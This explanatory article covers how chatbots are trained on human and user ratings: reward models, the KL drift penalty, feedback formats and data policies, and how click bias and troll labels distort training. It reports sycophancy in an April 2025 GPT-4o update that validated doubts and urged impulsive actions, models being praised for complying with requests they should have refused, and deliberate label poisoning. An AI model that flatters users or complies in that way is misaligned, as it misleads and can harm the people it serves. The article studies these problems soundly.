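# Training AI models on user feedback: what ratings of single answers can and cannot capture about harm and values

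## How human ratings train a chatbot

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Companies train these models partly on human judgements. People rate the model's answers as good or bad, where an answer is one output to one prompt, and the company trains the model to produce more answers like the good ones. Some raters are paid for this work. Others are people using the product, and anything they signal about an answer is called user feedback. One of the most common forms of user feedback is the thumbs rating, a one-click positive or negative mark on a single answer.

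When someone asks ChatGPT for a spreadsheet formula, gets one that doesn't work and clicks thumbs-down, OpenAI may pool that click with many others and use them to change the model. The changed model then answers everyone a little differently, including people who never rate an answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model added a training signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release, and the company counted the thumbs data among the likely causes of the flattery.

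User ratings change a model through a training procedure that researchers developed with annotators, people whom a company recruits to judge answers, usually under written guidelines. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure in detail for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The models in that paper are long obsolete, but the order of the training steps has lasted.

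### From continuing text to answering

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The developer runs the model over an enormous amount of internet text and repeatedly adjusts it to predict what comes next. A model that does this well can write fluently about nearly anything, but continuing a text differs from answering a question. Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3, which had only been pretrained, a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced more requests for stories. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. Both outputs are plausible continuations of a web page.

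The next step is supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further to change how it behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers and the developer trains the model to imitate them. For InstructGPT, this step used about 13,000 prompts. If a user submits an ideal answer to show what the model should have said, that answer would fit most directly into this step.

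Writing good answers is slow, though, and most people can tell a good answer from a bad one much more easily than they can write one, so the rest of the procedure relies on their ability to judge answers.

### Turning comparisons into scores

In a pairwise comparison, a person judges which of two answers to the same prompt is better. OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields six to thirty-six pairs per prompt. The developer then uses the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. OpenAI built its reward model from a smaller language model by replacing the last layer so that it output a single number instead of text.

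OpenAI's annotators also graded each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality, but the reward model learned from the comparisons alone. A comparison records only which answer won, so the scores have to come from somewhere. The standard device is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that every answer *y* has a score *r*(*y*), and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people will prefer one answer to the other:

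P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

The probability that a person prefers *y* to *y′* is the logistic function of the score of *y* minus the score of *y′*. The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a predicted 73% chance of being preferred, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

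The developer knows which answer won each comparison and uses this formula to look for scores that would have made those results likely. For each pair, the reward model's loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scored the preferred answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the total loss over tens of thousands of prompts.

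This formula depends only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves each prediction unchanged, so zero has no meaning until somebody assigns it one. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the example answers written by annotators averaged zero. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that an answer is good. Lambert points out in his textbook chapter on preference data that the winner of a comparison is often just better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

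The formula also assumes that preferences fit on a single scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit them. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, warn that real judgements may well not fit on a single scale. The section on contested questions covers what happens to the fitted scores when people disagree for good reasons. A thumbs rating applies to one answer, with no second answer whose score can be subtracted, so developers need a different loss for it, which the section on fine-tuning covers.

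Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of people whose ratings they weren't trained on. They split their annotators into five groups, trained the models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the unfamiliar group correctly 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for annotators whose judgements were used in training. The annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a reward model predicted an annotator's choice about as well as a colleague's choice would have. This is a respectable result, but it holds for a small, screened team and for prompts much like those in the training data.

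Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the learned preferences must generalize from the answers people judged to answers nobody has seen, from the collected prompts to new ones, and from the sampled annotators to all users. A click can therefore affect conversations other than the one in which it happened. For example, a reward model that has learned from the spreadsheet user's complaint will also score answers to prompts that user never wrote.

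### Training against the scores, and the drift penalty

The last step is reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a prompt, the model produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person judges the answers at this step, and the roughly 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for it carried no human labels. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control theory.

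A score is only a prediction of what people would think, and the prediction is most trustworthy near the kinds of answer they actually judged. Push a model hard enough towards high scores and it will find text that scores well and reads terribly. Lambert gives examples of models that have gone off the rails under this pressure: repeated text, sudden switches of language, a litter of special characters. Developers therefore charge the model for moving away from where it started. The objective, in the form Ouyang and colleagues used, is to maximise the average of

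r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here *x* is a prompt and *y* is the model's answer. π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of that answer under the model in training, π₀(*y* | *x*) is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how heavily the difference counts. The starting model is usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The average of the logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Most implementations of RLHF still use this drift penalty in 2026.

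Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02. If training makes an answer a hundred times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 4.6 and the penalty is about 0.09 points, far less than a one-point lead in score. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour. In theory, the best possible model under this objective multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(*r*/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A one-point lead therefore multiplies an answer's odds against its rival by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. Halpern and colleagues stress that errors that look minor in the scores can become very large in the behaviour of the finished model.

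The penalty measures only distance from the starting model, so it doesn't discourage bad habits that model already had. If the raters share a mistaken taste, the penalty discourages the model from following it, but it does the same for a sound one. It also doesn't prevent every side effect. InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation during RLHF, and when Ouyang and colleagues tried raising β, the scores on some of these tests never fully recovered. Mixing some pretraining back in worked better.

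Even so, annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. For the largest model, the two rounds of fine-tuning together used less than 2% as much computing power as pretraining. Because a fairly small amount of human judgement can greatly change how a very large model behaves, it matters whose judgement is used.

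Training current systems is more complicated. In OpenAI's 2025 account, both people and existing models write the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning combines many signals: whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the company's published description of how its models should behave, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal matters a great deal, but OpenAI did not publish the weights, so outsiders can't check how much user feedback counts. According to Lambert, no one outside the companies knows how the latest models balance human judgements against judgements by other AI models.

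### Annotators and users

OpenAI recruited about 40 annotators for InstructGPT through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. It tested candidates first, partly by checking that their rankings matched the researchers' own roughly 75% of the time. Of the 19 annotators who filled in a survey about themselves, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35.

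OpenAI's annotators worked from written guidelines and could take awkward cases to the researchers in a shared chat room. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore rank the same two answers in opposite orders at different stages of the project, and both rankings would be recorded as human preferences. Lambert and colleagues ask whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values, and leave the question open. Annotators who want to keep their jobs have a reason to follow the instructions.

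OpenAI's annotators saw the prompt and the answers, but did not know who had written the prompt or what that person would do with the result. They also lost nothing if an answer was wrong. OpenAI at first asked them to mark answers as potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

A user is in almost the opposite position. Nobody has screened her or given her guidelines on what a thumbs-up should mean, but she wrote the prompt, so she knows what she meant. She can paste the formula into the spreadsheet and see whether it works, and if it fails, she is the one who loses an afternoon.

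A user's stake in the answer makes her better informed but less impartial. Someone who asks whether her business plan is sound generally wants to hear that it is. Lambert reports that John Schulman, one of the researchers on InstructGPT, has asked whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the answers at all. The worry is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Perhaps partly for such reasons, companies differ in what they do with users' choices. Some train on them, and others use them only to compare models. Paid workforces still produce the preference datasets for the most popular models.

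Neither group represents the public. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts came from customers OpenAI had admitted from a waiting list, and that the first people on the list were OpenAI employees. They add that a business customer may want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which isn't necessarily what those people want.

### What a click can mean

Suppose a man asks a chatbot late at night, after a quarrel with his sister, to help him write a message cutting off contact with her. The chatbot replies that he is right to be angry and drafts a cold, well-written message, and he gives the reply a thumbs-up.

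When the user rates an answer highly, he may mean only that he liked it, which he knows better than anyone when he clicks. He may mean that it was good for him, but he could be wrong about that, and he will be a better judge in a month, when nobody is asking. Or he may mean that the model should treat everyone this way, so that people who write in anger about their families generally get agreement and a draft. Whether that policy is right depends on how it affects other people, including his sister and people he has never met, and he very likely wasn't thinking about any of them.

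For many answers the distinction makes no difference. The spreadsheet user disliked the broken formula, it did not help her, and nobody should get broken formulas. OpenAI is surely right that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The distinction matters when an answer can please people without helping them, as with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it largely because of their reaction. By the company's own description, the same model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The episode is evidence that liking is a poor guide to benefit in such conversations, but OpenAI reported no measurements of how those users fared afterwards, so we don't know how many people were hurt.

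Economists have made a related distinction for decades. Lambert and colleagues, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, separate choice (what do I want?) from preference (is X better than Y?). Users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button aren't told which of these questions to answer. Written guidelines encourage annotators to judge how the model should treat users in general, but the view they then apply is largely the company's. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT follows the preferences of their annotators and of the researchers who instructed them, and they don't claim that these are the right people to ask.

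When a user clicks to approve a draft, the reward model treats the click as a mark in favour of that answer, with no separate record of what he meant by it. The click shifts the reward model's scores, and training on those scores changes the chatbot for all of its users. He may have meant only that he liked the draft, but training applies his preference as a general rule.

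## Collecting ratings and ideal answers from users

To learn more about what a user thought than a click can show, chatbot makers have tried lists of reasons, boxes for written comments, choices between two answers, and ideal answers written out in full. The more detail a company asks for, the more work users have to do, and the fewer of them respond.

Companies have practical reasons to collect feedback from users as well as paid annotators. According to Lambert, a fairly small contract for paid preference data costs about $500,000, and a typical contract delivers the data in weekly batches over about six weeks. He adds that the data works best when the rated answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Users judge answers from the company's current models throughout the day without being paid.

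### What each format records and loses

When the spreadsheet user clicks thumbs-down, the company has her prompt, the model's formula and a single negative mark. It doesn't learn how annoyed she was, or whether the formula gave an error, gave the wrong total, or worked but came with six paragraphs of explanation she didn't want. An easily pleased user and a demanding one can both click thumbs-up on the same mediocre answer, and the company can't tell the two clicks apart. A rating can also depend on things outside the text. Lambert notes that users may think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast. If the spreadsheet user clicks nothing, the company can't tell whether she was content or had given up and closed the window.

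Reason categories help narrow down why a user gave a rating. After the click, the user ticks items on a short list, and the developer can count complaints by type. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, describe checkboxes that ChatGPT's users saw in May 2023, which sorted comments by whether an answer was helpful, honest and harmless. Any such list covers only the complaints its designers thought of. A user who finds an answer accurate and useful but unfair to a third person has to record that under "harmless" or leave it out.

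Designers also tend to ask for reasons only when a user dislikes an answer. Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a set of design guidelines from Amazon Web Services, has the list of reasons open after a thumbs-down. A developer who follows this pattern learns why users dislike answers but not why they like them. This is a problem if flattery is one of the reasons, although few people would give that reason even if asked.

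Free text lets users give reasons nobody anticipated. For example, a user can write that a spreadsheet formula fails because column D contains words as well as numbers. But reward models normally learn from comparisons, so somebody has to read the comment, or run a model over it, and turn it into a form that training can use. Lambert lists written feedback among the alternatives that developers have explored less, and describes it as a richer signal that needs more complicated data collection.

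In another format, users compare a new answer with the one they asked the chatbot to replace. In 2023, ChatGPT's users could mark the new answer as better, worse, or the same. This is close to a pairwise comparison, but people presumably ask for a second answer mostly when the first has disappointed them, so answers that worked at once are rarely compared. The user also always reads the original first. A rating of "the same" can mean that both answers were fine or that both were useless. The Bradley–Terry formula does not allow for draws, so a developer must either discard the "same" ratings or extend the formula.

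A side-by-side choice is a full pairwise comparison because both answers appear together and the company decides when to ask. Lambert reproduces a case in which ChatGPT showed him two answers with very similar content, each from a different trial model. He had to choose one anyway, and a choice between two answers this similar is mostly noise. Arena, a public website where people compare models, has a "tie" button for such cases.

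Some interfaces also let people say how strongly they prefer an answer. Lambert describes an early one that Anthropic built for annotators, with an eight-point scale and no midpoint. The company still reduced each judgement to a win or loss before training the reward model, so a slight preference counted as much as an overwhelming one. In long conversations, the chat usually continues from whichever answer the person picks, so she may pick the one she wants to keep talking about even if it isn't the better one.

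An ideal answer is the most informative kind of feedback, and supervised fine-tuning can use it almost unchanged. A user can type one into a comment box, but only if she knows the answer. She can rewrite a stiff email in her own voice or correct a fact about her company, but she can't supply a formula that she asked for because she couldn't write it herself. Ideal answers from users will therefore be strongest on style and local knowledge, and weakest on the questions where people most needed help.

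Companies can get around this by asking someone other than the user. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that trained reviewers read a subset of users' chats, judge whether the answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. The reviewer may well know more about spreadsheets than the user does. But he has only the chat to work out what she was trying to do, and he can't test his formula on her file.

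### ChatGPT's interface since 2022

Before ChatGPT, OpenAI released its models mainly to developers and researchers. ChatGPT let anyone with a web browser use a model and comment on it. At its launch in late 2022, OpenAI said it wanted to hear about harmful outputs in "real-world, non-adversarial conditions", meaning ordinary use rather than deliberate attempts to break the system. It also ran a feedback contest until the end of December. Entrants described possible risks and harms in their own words on an online form, and winners received $500 in credit towards OpenAI's paid services.

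Contest entrants could describe things that a rating of one answer can't easily express, such as a pattern across many conversations or a danger to people who had never used ChatGPT. By May 2023 the contest was over, and the interface collected user feedback on one answer at a time. Users could click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, write a comment after either, tick the boxes, and compare an answer with its regenerated version.

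OpenAI did use this feedback, and Cooper and Zafiroglu point to the company's report on GPT-4. OpenAI combined ChatGPT users' reports of false answers with further comparisons and trained reward models on both. This made GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Because the company mixed the two kinds of data, it is hard to say how much the users' reports helped. Factual errors are also well suited to this kind of feedback, since a user who knows the subject can spot them and a developer can check them.

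By May 2024 OpenAI had replaced the open comment box with a list of categories, and it sometimes asked users to choose between two answers. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe a narrowing from free-text forms to comment windows to single buttons that supply data for RLHF. They connect it with a growing number of users and a stabilizing system. That seems right, because a company can easily use millions of clicks in training, but nobody can read millions of comments.

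ChatGPT's feedback buttons may have changed over time. In *How does the Feedback really work?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant claims that ChatGPT had only a thumbs-down button at the time, so he had given only negative feedback for weeks. If he was right, OpenAI could count complaints from that period but couldn't calculate an approval rate. ChatGPT now has both thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which OpenAI's current help article, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, gives as examples of feedback.

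Cooper and Zafiroglu also argue that ChatGPT's design discouraged feedback from groups. They use the idea of an affordance, which is roughly what an object makes easy, hard or impossible for a particular person. Each rating came from one account and concerned one answer in one private conversation. Suppose thirty nurses on a ward notice that a chatbot keeps giving the same bad advice about a drug. They cannot discuss the answer inside the product and submit a joint judgement with their reasons. They can each click thumbs-down in their own chats, but the company then receives thirty unconnected complaints about slightly different answers. Cooper and Zafiroglu think this strengthens companies at the expense of users and the public, an argument discussed further in the section on rules agreed by a group.

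The interface also didn't let users revise a rating. If the spreadsheet user clicks thumbs-up because the formula seems to work, and in March finds that it has been leaving out every invoice from December, the company still has the rating she gave before she knew about the error. Entering the prompt again doesn't help much, because the model will probably produce a different answer and she would be rating that one.

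### What a click sends to the company

Anthropic and OpenAI treat a thumbs rating as permission to keep and use much more than the rated answer, though most people probably think of it as a remark about that answer alone. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company stores the entire related conversation when a user of its consumer products clicks either thumb. It excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied that content into the chat. OpenAI states that it may train on the whole conversation that contains the feedback.

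When someone submits feedback on Google's Gemini chatbot, Google can collect more than the rated conversation. A setting called Keep Activity lets the company save users' chats and use them to improve its models. If a user has turned it off and submits feedback, Google collects context that can include her last 24 hours of chats, along with any uploaded files and data from connected apps in those chats. A user who asks Gemini about a medical diagnosis in the morning and gives a recipe a poor rating in the evening may therefore send Google both conversations.

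It is reasonable to collect the earlier conversation along with a rating, because a prompt like "Make it shorter" is meaningless without the text that came before it, and whether an answer is good can depend on what the user said five messages earlier. But the context often includes other people. For example, a man who rates a draft message to his sister also sends the company his account of their quarrel without her consent.

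Opting out of training doesn't generally cover feedback. OpenAI says that users who have opted out can still click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that it may then train on the entire conversation. The March version of a policy page of the same name on the company's main website, *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), lacks that warning, so a user who read only that page would not have learned of the exception. If a Google user has Keep Activity off and submits no feedback, the company normally holds her chats for 72 hours and doesn't use them to improve its models. If she submits feedback, specially trained teams review it, and Google may use the material to develop its machine-learning products. Anthropic trains on ordinary chats if the user allows it, but it separately claims the right to train on feedback, with no exception for users who have refused permission for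 their chats.

Anthropic keeps feedback for up to five years and Google for up to three, while OpenAI's help article gives no period for feedback. Anthropic removes the link to the user's identity before using the feedback and doesn't combine it with her other conversations. Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. These protections are sensible, but if researchers can't connect a rating to the person who gave it, they can't ask her a month later whether the advice turned out well.

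Business customers mostly get stricter terms, though feedback can be an exception. OpenAI doesn't train on their data by default, but customers who build on its models can opt in, for instance by giving feedback in its online testing tool. Anthropic has the same default for commercial products, but its *Is my data used for training* adds that clicking a thumbs button may allow the company to train on the chat. An employee's click may therefore allow training on a chat that her employer probably assumes is excluded. In Gemini Notebook, Google doesn't let human reviewers see content from business and school accounts, even after a thumbs rating, according to its *What happens when you send feedback*.

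Meta distinguishes less between feedback and other interactions. In *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Naidu (2025) reports that Facebook's December 2025 privacy policy lists feedback on its AI among the interactions the company collects, along with prompts, answers and requested actions. Meta says it uses people's interactions with its AIs to improve those AIs. A Meta user's rating therefore adds information to a chat that the company may already be using.

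These policies may affect which answers people rate. A user who knows that a click sends the whole conversation has much more reason to avoid rating advice about her divorce than to avoid rating a recipe. Most users won't have read the policies, so the effect may be small. Still, it would leave companies with fewer ratings of the conversations where bad advice can hurt people most.

### Who clicks

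Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. They recruited through their own social media accounts, online forums and Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in studies. They warn that their respondents don't represent ChatGPT users in general or those who give feedback. More than three-quarters were under 35, 63.1% were men, and 21.3% worked or had worked in AI, machine learning or data science. Before people on Prolific could take part, a screening questionnaire asked whether they had submitted feedback, so the survey can't show what fraction of all users ever rate an answer.

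The survey is more useful for comparing the formats. Of the respondents, 76.0% had given a thumbs rating, 62.9% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29.0% had written a comment. Among those who had used the thumbs, 53.3% said they did so on at least about half the occasions when they used ChatGPT. This doesn't show what share of answers they rated, because one occasion can include forty answers and a single click, and people remember clicking more easily than not clicking. Finding that share would require dividing the number of ratings by the number of answers in the company's own logs, which Cooper and Zafiroglu didn't have.

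Researchers asked the 152 people who had written comments why they had done so the last time, and gave extra weight to each person's main motive when counting the answers. Wanting to contribute to AI development ranked first, with a weighted count of 159. Remarks about a particular use (94), technical problems (74) and suggestions for new features (73) followed. Social or ethical concern ranked last among the named motives (32). OpenAI had asked for reports of harm when it launched ChatGPT, but these users mostly saw themselves as helping to improve a product.

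Cooper and Zafiroglu attribute this largely to the design of the feedback features. That is plausible, but their survey can't establish it because everyone used the same interface. People may run into more broken code than ethical problems, or early users with a technical background may notice the code first. A company could test this by giving a random half of its users a different feedback window and comparing what the two groups write.

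People who give feedback also differ from those who don't. Within the sample, daily users were more likely to give thumbs ratings, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write comments, though both associations were weak. Only 17 of the 152 people who had written comments said they had heard back from OpenAI. In the forum thread, one person warns that a thumbs-down lowers an account's standing and puts it at risk. He offers no evidence, and others call the claim preposterous, but anyone who believes it may avoid rating bad answers down.

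Cooper and Zafiroglu also asked 78 people who had submitted no feedback for their reasons. The most common was that they hadn't known they could (27 people), followed by lack of time or interest (21). Another 17 were satisfied with ChatGPT and had felt no need to say so. This is a serious problem with counting clicks, because people can be silent because the answers were good.

### How equal satisfaction becomes unequal approval

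An example with invented numbers shows how much ratings can be distorted when most users don't leave one. A chatbot gives candid answers to 10,000 users and flattering answers to another 10,000. In each group, 8,000 users are satisfied and 2,000 are dissatisfied. Among satisfied users, 1% of those who got a candid answer click thumbs-up, compared with 3% of those who got a flattering one. A woman who has just been told that her novel is brilliant may feel like clicking the button, while one who has been told that her second chapter drags may be grateful but go straight back to work on it. Dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 4% of the time in both groups. The candid answers therefore get 80 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, while the flattering answers get 240 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, even though both satisfied the same number of users.

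| | Candid answers | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 240 |
| Thumbs-down | 80 | 80 |
| Approval among those who clicked | 50% | 75% |

Both groups were equally satisfied, but the company sees only the last three rows. It would reasonably conclude that people like the flattering answers much better, and training on the clicks would push the model towards flattery.

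The general relationship is simple. Let *s* be the share of users who are satisfied, *u* the chance that a satisfied user clicks thumbs-up, and *d* the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks thumbs-down. Then, on average,

thumbs-up ÷ thumbs-down = (s ÷ (1 − s)) × (u ÷ d)

Satisfied users outnumber dissatisfied ones by four to one for both candid and flattering answers. For candid answers, *u* ÷ *d* is one-quarter, which reduces the ratio to one to one, while for flattering answers it is three-quarters, which reduces it to three to one.

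These differences can easily outweigh real differences in quality. With the same click rates, candid answers would have to satisfy about 92% of users to reach the 75% approval that flattering answers get by satisfying 80%. Flattering answers could satisfy as few as 57% and still tie with the candid ones at 50% approval. More data doesn't help, because a hundred times as many users would give candid answers 8,000 thumbs-up and 8,000 thumbs-down, which is still 50%. The company would only become much more confident in a misleading number.

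If the company knew the click rates, it could correct for them. Each thumbs-up on a candid answer would stand for 100 satisfied users, each thumbs-up on a flattering answer for about 33, and each thumbs-down for 25 dissatisfied users. Multiplying would give the true totals for both groups, 8,000 satisfied and 2,000 dissatisfied. But to work out the click rates, the company has to know how many of the users who didn't click were satisfied, and it can't learn that from the clicks.

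### Asking users at random

The obvious remedy is for the company to pick answers at random and ask the users who received them for ratings, rather than wait for volunteers. If it asked 1,000 users in each group and all of them replied honestly, about 800 in each would say they were satisfied, and the false gap between the groups would disappear.

Not everyone will reply. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of dissatisfied users answer the request, along with 20% of users satisfied by a candid answer and 25% of those satisfied by a flattering one. The company then receives 160 positive and 60 negative ratings for candid answers, and 200 positive and 60 negative for flattering ones. Approval is 73% for candid answers and 77% for flattering ones, so some distortion remains, but the gap has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 4. The company also knows whom it asked, so it can see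 how many people ignored the request for each kind of answer. With volunteered clicks, it can't separate people who considered rating an answer from people who never noticed the button.

The company also has to decide whether to sample answers or users. If it samples answers at random, someone who sends 50 prompts a day will influence the results far more than someone who sends one a week. That may be the right way to measure the typical answer, but to learn about the typical user, the company should sample users at random first and then pick one answer for each.

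Side-by-side choices already share part of this advantage, because the company decides when to show them. Lambert notes that Midjourney offers several images for each request and that image-generation companies train on which one the user selects. These companies gain more of the advantage because most people who want a picture have to pick one anyway, so more of them give feedback. A chatbot has no equally natural point at which to ask for a choice, since a user who wants one answer usually doesn't want to read two.

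Requesting ratings at random can correct for who chooses to rate, but the company is still measuring satisfaction. If flattery satisfies more people, flattering answers will get higher ratings even in a perfect random sample, and training on those ratings will teach the model to flatter. Random sampling also misses people who don't use the product, such as the sister of the man with the angry draft.

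## Sorting useful feedback from noise and manipulation

Even if a company asks a random sample of users for ratings, it will get some that it shouldn't train on. People hit the wrong button, give a low rating when a model refuses something it should refuse, or praise a terrible answer as a joke. The damage depends mostly on whether these bad ratings are randomly distributed or skew in the same direction.

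### Ratings that aren't about the answer

Accidental clicks do the least harm because they are random. Suppose, for illustration, that one click in ten hits the wrong thumb button. An answer that 80% of raters like will show 74% approval, and one that 60% like will show 58%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the more popular answer stays ahead, and with enough clicks the company can still detect the difference. A click was probably accidental if the user reversed it within seconds or made it before she could have read the answer, and the company loses little by discarding it.

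A thumbs-down on a correct refusal is harder to deal with, because the user really did dislike the answer. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for his former girlfriend's new address, the chatbot declines, and he clicks thumbs-down. His rating doesn't show whether the refusal was right, so the company has to decide that for itself before it can discard the rating.

Meta ran into this problem when it trained on heart reactions to its Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model to predict whether an answer would receive a heart, as about 0.1% of messages do. The reward model gave some valid refusals low scores. Training treated every answer without a heart as a negative example, and people rarely send hearts to a refusal, so this could happen even when users weren't angry. Han and colleagues tried to remove these refusals with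 a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They kept the data and relied on a separate safety reward model to offset the effect.

Refusals seem to explain few complaints overall. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied what people type after reading an answer. Refusals made up less than 3% of the sampled answers, and were about as common among answers that drew praise as among those that drew complaints. Answering requests that should be refused may matter more. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and when Liu and colleagues read some of them, they found users praising models for complying with requests the models should have refused. A filter that looks only for angry users will miss this praise.

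Ratings also depend on the topic. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often send one to close a conversation warmly. Suppose wedding toasts usually get 90% approval and tax questions 60%. A tax answer with 70% approval is then better than usual for its topic, while a toast with 80% is worse than usual. The company can correct for this by comparing each answer's rating with those of answers to similar prompts. Pairwise comparisons avoid much of the problem because both answers respond to the same prompt.

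### Complaints typed into the conversation

Many users who never click thumbs up or thumbs down will type a correction such as "no, label the y-axis" instead. This explains what went wrong, so it should be more useful than a click. Liu and colleagues tested this on two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where people try out models, and WildChat comes from a chatbot that people could use for free in return for sharing their logs. In the 109 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

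Finding these messages automatically adds noise. When GPT-4o-mini searched the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages it marked as feedback were correct.

For the training test, Liu and colleagues took 20,000 conversations from each collection in which a user had complained, and had GPT-4o-mini use the complaints to rewrite the criticised answers. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers. GPT-4o-mini was stronger than the models in the logs, so its answers would probably have helped even without the complaints. For comparison, they also trained on answers it wrote from scratch to randomly chosen messages. They tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones.

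| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, random messages | MT-Bench, complaints used | WildBench, random messages | WildBench, complaints used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench prompts already spell out what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the prompts less closely. This is plausible but still a guess. Training the model towards praised answers and away from criticised ones, without using the content of the feedback, also gave mixed results. With LMSYS data, it left Vicuna's MT-Bench score unchanged and lowered its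 WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the complaints are useful and that automatic judges fail to detect this. They asked a larger and a smaller model to revise 1,000 real answers that users had criticised, with and without the criticism in view. The larger model fixed the problem 89% of the time with the criticism and 70% without it. The smaller one fixed it 53% of the time with the criticism and 26% without. They then asked a strong model to pick the better answer in cases where only the revision made with the criticism had fixed the problem. It picked that revision 34% of the time when the larger model had written it and 54% when the smaller one had.

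These figures are less reliable than they look, because a model also judged which revisions had worked, and it agreed only weakly with human checkers (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted known errors in good answers, agreement was strong (0.81) and feedback still helped. So a user's complaint does seem to help a model repair the answer it refers to. The WildBench losses remain valid, since they were measured on new questions after training.

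Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to discard complaints that applied only to the user who made them. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and then say it should be vegan, but other people who ask for a pasta recipe may not want a vegan one. A model classified only 47.9% of the complaints as ones that should apply to every user who makes the same request, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of the classifications they checked.

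### Trolls and coordinated campaigns

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study from Meta, examined deliberate sabotage by dividing users into helpers and trolls. In its main experiment, simulated users labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learned from the labels. With helpers alone, the classifier's error rate was 4%. When half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, it rose to 31%. Careless users who labelled at random equally often raised it only to 16%.

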